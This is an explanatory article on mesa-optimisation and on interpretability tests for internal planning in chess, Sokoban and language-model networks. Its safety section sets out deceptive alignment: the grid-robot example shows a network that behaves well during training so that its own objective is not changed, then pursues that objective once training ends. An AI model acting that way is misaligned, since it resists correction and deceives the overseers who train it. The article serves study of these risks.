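# Testing trained neural networks for internal planning and mesa-optimisation

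## Learned optimisers and the tools for looking inside a network

Mesa-optimisation occurs when training produces a neural network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that for a given input it searches for an output that scores well on an objective represented inside it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, worry about such networks because their internal objective may differ from the training objective. To test for one, they look for internal planning. A network plans internally if it computes future actions or states and uses them in any way to choose its present action. A network that doesn't plan relies on heuristics, rules that map features of the present situation to an action without computing what follows. Planning and good heuristics can produce the same actions, so observing a network's actions is often not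 enough to tell which it uses. The tests for planning come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a chess position written as numbers, into an output, such as a probability for each legal move. It does this in layers, each of which uses its own weights to combine the numbers computed by the layer before it. These intermediate results are called activations, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues,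 2021) examines a version of the game-playing system AlphaZero that has 20 such layers. There are 16,384 activations at the end of each layer, and no programmer assigned a meaning to any of them.

Many of the networks in this field are transformers, which keep a separate set of activations for each part of the input. These parts are tokens (roughly words or word fragments) in a language model, and the 64 squares of the board in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights. Components called attention heads carry information from one part to another.

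Training begins with random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats. McGrath and colleagues ran a million such steps, each on a batch of 4,096 chess positions. Training is therefore optimisation in the ordinary sense, a search through possible settings of the weights for one with a low loss.

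Reinforcement learning applies the same idea where there is no list of correct answers. The network acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. For example, in the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each stands on a target. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target, minus 1 for taking it off, 10 for finishing the level and minus 0.1 for every step. None of these rewards is for planning itself, so if the network plans, it does so because planning helped it earn them.

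### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

The vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper counts a system as an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent meets the definition because it searches through weights. It is the *base optimiser*, and it selects among networks using the *base objective*. Sometimes the trained network is also an optimiser, called a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word that the paper glosses as "below", in contrast to "meta". The *mesa-objective* is the criterion by which the mesa-optimiser selects among its own possible outputs. Programmers write down the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which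 is whatever training happened to find that performed well.

Suppose two small networks receive a map of a maze and must output the next step. The first generates several routes, predicts where each leads, scores them by whether they reach the exit and outputs the first step of the best one. This network is a mesa-optimiser, and its mesa-objective is reaching the exit. The second has learned to keep a wall on its left and turns accordingly at each junction. It is not a mesa-optimiser, even in mazes where both networks take the same path. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that an ordinary image classifier is produced by optimisation but does not generally perform any, and that a table storing the right answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser.

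Their definition thus concerns the algorithm a system runs, not its behaviour. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very effectively but does no searching itself, because its designer did that. Any system can be described as maximising something, if only the objective of behaving exactly as it does, so such a description gives no information about the system's mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to mean a network that implements an optimisation algorithm, and they caution against the common misreading that the term implies a second agent inside the network.

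The definition is less precise than it looks. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define", and the 2019 paper acknowledged that it would be hard to judge whether a given model qualified without a general, precise definition and more insight into networks. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues have nevertheless since presented a Sokoban network with only 1.28 million weights as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. Whether that label fits depends partly on how one distinguishes between looking ahead, holding a plan and searching among plans.

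### Networks that play games, and the search around them

Board games are convenient for studying planning in networks, because people know how to write a planner for them by hand and so know what a planner's computations would involve. The usual training recipe comes from AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A single network takes a position *s* and returns a vector **p** of probabilities over the possible moves and a number *v* that estimates the outcome of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The policy network, or policy head, produces the probabilities, and the value network, or value head, produces the estimate. In AlphaZero, both take their input from the same stack of layers.

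Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a hand-written program, uses this network to explore future positions. It runs a series of simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path through a tree of possible continuations, favouring moves that the search has rarely visited, that the policy network rates as likely and that have led to good values so far. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network estimates its value, and the search averages that estimate into the record of every move along the path. McGrath and colleagues used 800 simulations for each move of the training games. Moves that keep looking good receive more simulations, so the search rates each move available in the current position by its number of visits.

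Training then turns the verdict into a lesson for the network. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the standard conversion from visit counts to probabilities:

π(a | s) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

Here *N(s, a)* is the number of visits to move *a*, and τ is a temperature that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose that 800 simulations divide among three moves as 600, 150 and 50. With τ at 1 the target probabilities are 75%, about 19% and about 6%. With τ at 0.5 the formula squares the counts, and the favourite's share rises to about 94%. The weights θ then change so as to reduce the loss

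l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

in which *z* is the actual result of the game. The first term pulls the value estimate towards that result, the second pulls the policy towards the search probabilities, and the third discourages large weights. The updated network guides the search in the next games, whose visit counts supply the next targets.

This choice of target matters for the question of planning because the visit counts depend on positions several moves ahead, and the policy network must predict them from the present position alone, in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. McGrath and colleagues point out that the loss indirectly pushes the policy network to predict the consequences of its actions. The network could respond by learning very many heuristics that correlate with the visit counts, or by learning to compute some of the continuation itself, and we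 can't tell which from the training method alone.

Researchers therefore switch the outer search off. With MCTS running, a chess program plans because a programmer wrote the planner, so finding planning would be no discovery. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) use only Leela's policy network, which takes one position as input and returns one set of move probabilities. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Any planning found in this network was learned during training. Researchers don't need this precaution for the Sokoban networks, which never had an outer search program.

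### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. In a typical example, McGrath and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on a large set of positions from human games, saved the activations at one layer and labelled each position with the value of a chess concept, such as whether the opponent threatens mate. They then fitted the formula **w**ᵀ**z** + b, where **z** is the list of activations and **w** is a list of learned coefficients, with a penalty that drives most coefficients to zero. They used up to 100,000 positions for fitting and another 30,000 for the final test. The accuracy on those unseen positions measures how easily a simple model can recover the concept from that layer.

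The word "easily" matters because the position on the board already determines every concept in the study, so no layer can contain information that the input lacked. But a layer can put that information into a form that a simple formula can use. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probe on the raw input as a control. They ran a second control with random numbers as labels, to check that the probe was not just fitting arbitrary targets. Most researchers keep their probes simple for the same reason. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the view that a linear probe is more likely to pick out features that the network itself uses, while a more powerful probe may work out the answer itself.

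Even a simple and accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used artificial data to train networks on a task, then probed them for properties irrelevant to it. The probes still beat chance by a wide margin, even for a property distributed as random noise, so networks evidently encode some things incidentally. A probe might also detect something that usually accompanies its target, such as an exposed king instead of a mate threat. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a concept from such a confounder.

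These limits affect one of their own conclusions. The accuracy of the mate-threat probe rose through AlphaZero's layers, and they reasonably took this as a sign that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead. But the probe doesn't show whether the threat, once computed, influences the move. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form too complicated for a linear formula. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that to show a network uses the information, one has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

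### Activation patching, log odds and ablation

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, but overwrites the activations at one chosen place, such as the output of a single layer, with the saved ones before the forward pass continues. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carried information about which landmark was named. Repeating this for every layer and token position shows where the information matters. In chess, the other input can be the same position with one piece added or removed.

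The direction of the swap affects what the result means. Putting activations from the altered ("corrupted") input into a run on the original ("clean") input tests whether they were necessary for the original answer. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results, using a toy circuit in which component C fires if either A or B fires. Corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still makes C fire, so an experimenter who ran only that test would wrongly dismiss A. Real language models have similar backup components, which take over when another component fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked much less important than it was.

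Patching also traces only what differs between the two inputs. The Louvre and the Colosseum are both landmarks, so the experiment will not find whatever part of the model detects that the answer should be a location. The choice of inputs is therefore part of the hypothesis, and a poor choice can miss a mechanism altogether. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of corrupting the input and measuring the effect can also lead to different conclusions about the same model.

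Studies of chess networks usually measure the effect of an intervention in log odds. If a move has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. One of the interventions by Jenner and colleagues lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size divides the odds by about 6.6, which takes a move from 50% to about 13%, or from 90% to about 58%. The change in percentage points therefore depends on the starting probability.

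Ablation is a blunter intervention in which the experimenter removes a component, typically by setting its activations to zero, and measures how much the output worsens. It needs no second input and can target something as small as a single number in an attention head, but it can't show which information mattered. In the Colosseum example, zeroing a layer would disrupt information about the landmark, the grammar and the language of the sentence together.

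Zero ablation may also simply break the network. The ablated activations may never have been zero during training, and *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, classes zero ablation as outside the network's normal range by construction. If performance collapses, the cause may be the unusual activations more than the loss of anything useful. Replacing the activations with their average over many inputs is somewhat less disruptive, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. They generally prefer patching to either method.

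### The logit lens

The logit lens shows what a network would output if it stopped early. In most transformers, each layer adds its contribution to a running total, and a final stage converts the total into raw scores (logits) and then into probabilities. The lens takes the running total after, say, the fifth layer and feeds it directly to the final stage, which has the same effect as zeroing the contributions of all later layers. Leela rescales its running total after every addition, so the simple version does not work there. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the lens by zeroing the later contributions but keeping the rescaling steps.

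They then tested whether the policies made sense as chess by having them play one another. On the Elo scale of playing strength, the policy after the first layer scored 609, the one after the eleventh 1,082 and the full network 2,268. So the lens extracts a meaningful chess policy at each depth, and most of the improvement comes in the last few layers.

The lens can show when an answer first becomes readable and whether it persists through the later layers. Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in the middle of the network but another move ranked first at the end, which no test of the final output could have detected. The lens does not show how the network arrived at a move, since a heuristic and a calculation of the next three moves would both appear as a high probability on the same square. It could also miss a plan held in the middle layers,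 because the final stage can read only activations in the form it was trained to read.

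## Why a planner inside a network would matter for safety

Much of the interest in finding plans inside networks comes from a 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues. They argued that training may produce networks that search, but that it only loosely determines what those networks search for. A network that searches well for the wrong thing could then do more damage than one that follows bad rules. They had no experiment to support this and called their work speculative. They were certain that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

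### Why training might favour a network that searches

Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding good actions in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can do all of this work in advance and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics, or it can produce a network that does some of the work each time it runs. Tic-tac-toe needs no search because a few simple rules give perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the best chess programs of 2019 relied on hand-written search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network that played chess well without hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

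They support the idea with a small model. Suppose an environment contains *N* different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has *P* bits of work to spend. Building a network that does *x* bits of search whenever it runs costs *f(x)* of those bits. Training has to divide the remainder among all *N* situations, so the total work that goes into each one is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

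The *x* is not divided by *N*, because the network can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. As an invented example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and building a search that adds 10 bits uses 200 of it. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while tuning and search together give 90, so the search doesn't help. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives each one 1 bit, and adding the search raises that to 10.8.

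The model probably overstates the advantage of search. Real situations overlap, and a rule such as "don't leave the queen undefended" helps in millions of chess positions, so training doesn't have to instil it separately for each one. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. It gives a reason to expect more pressure towards search as environments become more varied, but it doesn't establish whether any particular network searches.

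Their other main argument is that a planner can be more compact than a memorised solution. Training tends to favour simple solutions, partly through explicit penalties such as the one on large weights in AlphaZero's loss. A short program that can find a route through any maze takes less space than a list of every turn through a long one. If the pressure towards simplicity were strong enough, training on a single maze could therefore produce a general maze-solver.

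Some features of training make learned search less likely. Search takes time, so a penalty on running time favours answers worked out in advance. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to improve the network at least roughly, and a partial search algorithm may not improve it at all. A hand-written outer search should also reduce the need for a learned one, although in AlphaZero that search also supplies the policy network's training targets. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be more likely in recurrent networks, which carry activations over from one time step to the next and so have longer to compute. The Sokoban networks are recurrent. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that a network that has to predict people, who plan, might learn how to plan and reuse that ability, which is a reason to look for planning in language models.

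### Why the network's objective may be the wrong one

In the interview with AXRP, Hubinger divided the problem of alignment in two. *Outer alignment* means getting the loss function to express what people want, and *inner alignment* means getting the mesa-objective to match the loss function. Hubinger and colleagues show why inner alignment doesn't come automatically with a pair of equations, which assume for simplicity that the mesa-optimiser plans perfectly:

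θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ for its policy, the rule by which it turns inputs into actions. The network selects the policy that does best on its own objective, *O*_mesa. Training then selects the weights whose policy does best on the base objective, *O*_base. Training scores only the network's actions, so any two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions during training receive the same score. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, regards the lack of a formal connection between the two objectives as the whole point of the inner alignment problem. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he writes that without such a connection we can guarantee very little about what a mesa-optimiser will pursue.

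Suppose, for example, that a network is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, and they lead to different behaviour only when the network meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. More informative training data does not always help. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. Because of the delay, the training data show that the reward follows the lamp and not the button press. But a network that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so training does not favour either.

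Training may even favour the wrong objective, because pursuing a proxy often takes less computation. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a dislike of pain. Without that dislike, a child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Many objectives besides the intended one also fit the training data, so some of them are likely to be simpler than it.

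The paper calls a mesa-optimiser *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and *robustly aligned* if the two agree everywhere.

- **Proxy alignment** occurs when the robot pursues something that merely goes together with cleanliness in training. One robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. This cleans the floor, until the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner, and vacuums floors until it discovers the soil in a potted plant.
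- **Approximate alignment** occurs when the network has learned roughly the right objective but cannot represent it exactly.
- **Suboptimality alignment** occurs when a mistake makes a misaligned robot behave well. A robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist will clean a room if it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. It stops being useful when it learns better.

In the last case, knowing more makes the robot behave worse, which is a problem because people are trying to make it more capable.

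The potted plant also shows why a planner might be more dangerous than a faulty heuristic. A robot that simply drives in rows with its vacuum running may well blunder in an unfamiliar room, but it won't look for soil as the planner will. The better the planner plans, the more soil it will find. As Hubinger and colleagues put it, its capabilities might generalise while its objective does not. *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (Garriga-Alonso, 2023) connects this with instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different long-term goals share certain intermediate steps, such as seizing resources. If that thesis is right, a planner could be dangerous with any of a wide range of wrong objectives.

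A bad heuristic in a car's brakes can do more harm than a Sokoban planner with the wrong objective, because the brakes can kill someone and the planner can only push boxes to the wrong squares. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about mesa-optimisers whose objectives and search methods extend to the real world.

### Deceptive alignment

The most worrying case in the paper is one in which good behaviour during training is itself part of the plan. A mesa-optimiser is *deceptively aligned* if it acts as though it had the base objective because it has worked out that training would otherwise change it. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this:

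1. Its objective extends beyond the next change to its weights, so that it has something to lose from being changed.
2. It can model the fact that training selects for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end at some point, because training finishes or because of something it does itself.

In one illustration, training rewards a robot on a small grid for going to corner A, but the robot's own objective is for a robot to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective and it goes to A in the remaining four, so B gets one visit. If it goes to A in both training runs, its objective stays the same and it can go to B in the other three. A robot that knows this and plans to maximise visits to B will therefore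 do what training rewards until training ends.

Each condition is hard to meet. A network has no reason to protect its later self if its objective covers only the present episode, and it can't pretend to share the training objective if it knows nothing about its training. The chess and Sokoban networks in this field show no sign of meeting the second condition, and their inputs don't describe how they were trained. Hubinger and colleagues also note that a deceptive network has to spend some of its computation looking for opportunities to defect, which should put it at a disadvantage when computation is scarce. But it can also be more compact, because it can learn about the base objective from its surroundings instead of storing all of it. They could not say which effect would be stronger.

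If deceptive alignment is possible, however, behavioural tests, the usual way of checking a system, become less reliable. The robot on the grid passes every test that resembles training. Further training may not help either, since an update made after a detected lapse could improve the network's planning instead of its objective. These limits are a reason to examine the network's internals.

### Objections to the argument

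Many alignment researchers accept that a network could acquire a harmful goal but doubt that it would need to search to pursue it. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguishes between two kinds of process that people call optimisation. In selection, a system generates and compares many candidates before settling on one. In control, it steers the world as it goes, the way a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room. The 2019 definition covers only selection. In trained networks, Demski calls the two kinds *mesa-search* and *mesa-control*.

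A mesa-controller can be much more sophisticated than a thermostat. For example, a rocket's computer could have a model of its flight and a stored target, and calculate the right thrust directly from equations. It would never compare routes, but it would pursue its target through unforeseen winds, even if someone had stored the wrong target. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski therefore considers whether the critical feature is instead that a system represents its objective separately from its model of the world and combines the two to plan. Such a network could satisfy all three conditions for deceptive alignment without search. Even humans, the paper's own example of mesa-optimisers, may not have an explicit objective function in their brains.

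Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they added that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Their focus on search is still partly justified, because a system that searches can find good actions in situations that its designers did not anticipate and its training did not cover. But a test that looks only for comparisons between candidate plans would miss a mesa-controller.

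The next objection concerns how likely deceptive networks are. Hubinger and colleagues reason that most objectives that fit the training data are not the intended one, so most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on *scheming* (roughly, deceptive alignment in pursuit of power), makes a related argument that many different goals would give a network a reason to scheme, while only a few would lead it to do well in training without scheming. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of these arguments. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

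Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. They consider a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that answer those 992 correctly has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get most other problems wrong. The counting argument would predict that the network learns one of them, but such networks learn to add. Networks can represent the bad solutions, but gradient descent does not find them in ordinary training. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and found that their weights were close to those of the good networks. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer what training will find from how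 many alternatives there are, and they put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, defended a corrected version of the argument. In this version, simpler functions are more likely than complex ones because more settings of a network's weights produce them, so it correctly predicts that networks learn to add. But a simple objective may not be the intended one. One commenter argued that a capable schemer with any goal would give the right answers in training, so good performance there does not narrow down the goal. Another replied that if the argument rests entirely on simplicity, it is unclear what the counting contributes.

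The parody succeeds against the crude version of the argument. It works less well against the worry about objectives, because the addition network faced new problems of the same kind as the old ones. The maze network could also generalise perfectly to thousands of new mazes with red doors, and we still would not know whether it was looking for doors or for red things. But Belrose and Pope cite evidence that training performance also predicts performance on fairly different data, which makes it more likely that networks learn what people intended. The two sides disagree about how far this evidence applies to a system that models its own training, and neither has measured this directly.

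Belrose and Pope also doubt that finding an inner objective would tell us much. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes several plans, a classifier estimates the risk that each will lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the safest. The system searches and has an explicit objective, but it would not blackmail the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits, because the language model is unlikely to propose that and there is no reason for the classifier to give it an extreme score. With a very large number of proposals, the system would more likely choose something absurd, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. That plan would be bad for patients, but it isn't scheming. A system's behaviour therefore depends on where its candidate plans come from as well as on how it scores them, so predicting that behaviour requires studying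 both.

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, objects to dividing the problem into an outer and an inner half. The division suggests that we should write a loss function that captures exactly what we want and then make the network adopt it as its objective. Turner thinks each of these tasks is harder than the original problem. He sees a loss function as a tool for shaping a network, which need not resemble the result any more than a chisel resembles a statue. On this view, an imperfect loss function might still produce a network with good objectives.

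That is a serious objection to a particular research strategy, but there is still reason to look inside networks. If a network can acquire an objective that differs from its loss function, for better or worse, somebody has to find out which objective it acquired. Hubinger and colleagues didn't insist on solving both halves either. They thought it might be better to prevent mesa-optimisers from arising, since a network that doesn't optimise may never push a flawed loss function to a harmful extreme.

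### What finding a planner would make possible

The most immediate benefit of finding a plan inside a network would be a warning before the network carries it out. If the network computes its later actions before it takes the first one, and someone can decode them, an overseer could read the plan and stop it. This would work even if nobody knew the network's objective, provided the plan itself looked bad. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), an interview with Filan, Jenner said it would be nice to have a general method for telling whether a model plans internally. If the method could also locate the planning, researchers would know which part of the model to study or intervene on.

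Finding a network's objective would be more useful than finding a plan, because the objective also bears on plans the network has not made yet. Taufeeque and colleagues aim to tell reliably whether a network is an optimiser and what its true goal is. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that training could also use such knowledge to select networks for their internal workings as well as their performance. They saw a risk in this, because the training process might then have to be better at finding problems than the network is at hiding them.

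The most ambitious proposal is Wentworth's *retargeting the search*. Suppose a network contains a general-purpose search procedure that takes a goal as one of its inputs, and also an internal concept of what its designers want. If researchers could find both, they could feed the concept into the procedure as its goal. The network would keep all its planning skill and apply it to the new goal, and nobody would have to retrain it or write the goal as a loss function.

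For this to work, the network must keep its goal in one compact place, a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that achieves the goal. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce one. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully separated network, able to pursue any goal, would have to store a great deal of information that is useless for the goal it actually has. A chess network can instead build the aim of winning into thousands of specialised judgements about pawns and kings. In the hospital example, changing the score would also have little effect if the system never proposed the plans that the new goal required.

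### How much researchers think it is worth

Garriga-Alonso thinks learned planning is the most likely source of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) "without human intervention". He says this is by no means all or even most of the existential risk, but he considers it important enough to be worth eliminating completely. He also points out that people had discussed the worry for a long time with very little empirical work. He wants to find out whether networks acquire long-term goals in practice and how one could tell.

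Jenner is much more reserved about the chess study he wrote with colleagues. In a post, he calls the results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety", and notes that his co-authors might disagree. The study found that Leela represents future moves and uses them, but the usual safety arguments concern a search with a compact, explicit objective that could be swapped for another. Jenner did not expect to find such an objective in Leela and did not look for one specifically. He thinks it quite unlikely that Leela has one, since a chess network could search without representing the aim of winning anywhere. He also doubts that a vague, high-level understanding of a network's algorithm would be directly useful for safety, and suspects that a probe might often find the dangerous parts more easily.

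The two estimates are compatible, because Garriga-Alonso is judging the danger from planners with long-term goals, while Jenner is judging how much one result about chess reduces it. A result would matter more if it came from a system closer to the ones people worry about. Jenner told Filan that chess is an unusually clean domain and that planning in a language model might look quite different. He expected similar work on language models to be much harder, but probably more relevant.

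## Deciding what would count as planning

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues found that a Sokoban network solved more levels when they gave it extra time to compute at the start, and they concluded that it planned. Taufeeque and colleagues later studied the same kind of network and pointed out that the earlier team had never defined planning precisely. Anyone who tests for planning has to say which computation they are looking for, what it would leave in the activations, and what result would count against it, because otherwise almost any result will seem to fit.

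### One position, five ways to solve it

Jenner and colleagues use a chess position in which White's only winning move is to sacrifice a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. This opens a line to the black king, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. A network that outputs "knight to g6" could have found the move in at least five ways. If we add a black bishop that can capture on h4, the sacrifice no longer works, and the network's behaviour would depend on how it found the original move.

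A look-up table stores positions together with their best moves. It only has to check whether the current board matches a stored one, so nothing in it represents the rook's later move. Once we add the bishop, the table has no answer unless it also contains the new position. A table also can't explain how well chess networks play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about 530 million positions from ten million games. The network solved 95.4% of their 10,000 test puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training set.

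A single-position heuristic computes features of the current board, such as whether the king has few free squares and whether a knight can reach a square near it, but not Black's reply. It would still recommend the sacrifice with the bishop on the board, unless the network also had a rule about guarded squares.

A multi-move pattern is a combination that the network has stored as a whole, such as knight to g6, pawn takes, rook mates. Strong human players have memorised many of them. A network that recognised the pattern could have the rook's move in its activations and use it to choose the knight's move, without working out the positions in between. Some readers of the Leela study suspect that its network does this. Such a network would still sacrifice the knight after we add the bishop, unless the stored pattern requires h4 to be safe.

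Look-ahead along one line requires more, because the network has to compute Black's reply, the rook's move and what follows from it, including whether the king can escape or Black can take the rook. It should therefore reject the sacrifice when the bishop is there, even if no training position included such a bishop. But it has no second line to compare with the first, so something else, perhaps a heuristic, has to supply another move.

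A network that searches also computes other lines, such as one that begins with a capture and one that begins with a quiet rook move. It needs a value for each line and a way to select the best. It should reject the sacrifice and play the best alternative. If an experimenter lowered the value of the knight line inside the network, it should switch to the first move of the next-best line.

The bishop test can rule out particular heuristics but not heuristics in general, because a network with enough of them would have one for guarded squares. Behaviour can also make a network that plans look as if it doesn't. In one game, a smaller network from the same chess study could force checkmate in three moves or in five. It began the longer mate, and nothing guaranteed that it would continue with it on the next move, because its training labels gave every forced mate a value of 100%. Ruoss and colleagues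 describe this as a failure to commit to a plan. However, their network's only input is the current board, so even if it worked out a complete plan at every move, it couldn't keep that plan for the next move and might still waver between the two mates.

### What Taufeeque and colleagues mean by a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues define a *plan* as a sequence of future actions, {a_t for all t > t₀}. This alone says nothing about the inside of a network, since the turns that a wall-following robot is going to make are also a sequence of future actions. Their next definition says what it takes for a network to contain the plan. Let *z_t* be the network's present activations, *s_k* a hypothetical later state of the game, and *m* a simple model such as a logistic regression. The network *causally represents* the plan if two conditions hold:

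1. Prediction: *m* can extract the plan with sufficient accuracy, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average for later steps k > t.
2. Causality: changing *z_t* alters the plan in the way that *m* predicts, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) still holds after the change.

The model receives a hypothetical state because a plan can take the form "if a box is on this square, push it right", and one has to specify the square to read off the action. Like any probe, the model has to be simple enough that it can't solve the rest of the level from *s_k* by itself. The definition requires "sufficient" accuracy without setting a threshold, so researchers have to choose one or compare their probe with a baseline.

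The causality condition excludes information that the network contains but does not use. For example, one of the Sokoban probes scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, but edits based on it changed the player's action as intended in only 7% of cases. The condition also excludes the wall-follower. A simple model could predict its turns from the later states alone, but changing its present activations would not change its route.

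A stored multi-move pattern could meet both conditions, since neither concerns how the plan got into the activations. The definition of *search* does, because it requires the network to generate several possible plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. The plans may be partial, and the evaluation may use heuristics instead of an exact picture of the future board, but the network must explicitly represent the competing plans. A network can therefore have a causally represented plan without searching, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that their network is an example.

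These definitions suit games, where a researcher can specify a later state exactly. Text has no equivalent of a board position, so *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes separate criteria for labelling a forward pass as planning or improvisation. It also reports examples in which the criteria are inconclusive.

### Searches that don't look like search

Even a precise definition of search may not fit the way trained networks search. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) argues that our idea of search comes from a small sample of algorithms, most of which people wrote by hand. MCTS and the route-finding algorithm A* generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the results to refine the next candidates. Gradient descent might produce networks that search quite differently.

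One alternative that humans use is to compress the problem. Chess masters remember positions better than novices because they store groups of pieces as single units, and the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. If a network searched over such units, its candidates wouldn't correspond to individual moves. Its representations would also be harder to detect, because compression removes the regularities that distinguish a signal from noise.

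The other is to search over constraints. In the example position, a network could start from the rook's mate on h4 and compute what prevents it, a pawn shielding the king. A capture on g6 would draw the pawn away, and the knight can go to g6 to provoke that capture. This finds the sacrifice without listing alternative first moves or giving each a value. An experimenter who tested for several competing lines would find none and might wrongly conclude that the network used a heuristic.

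Researchers have since found learned algorithms that are unlike the textbook ones. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a graph, a set of points with one-way links between them. Instead of trying one path after another, the transformers stored the set of points reachable from every point at once, and each layer merged these sets into larger ones. If 3 was reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the next layer recorded that 5 was reachable from 1. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a Sokoban-playing network that extends its plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, then prunes the parts that fail.

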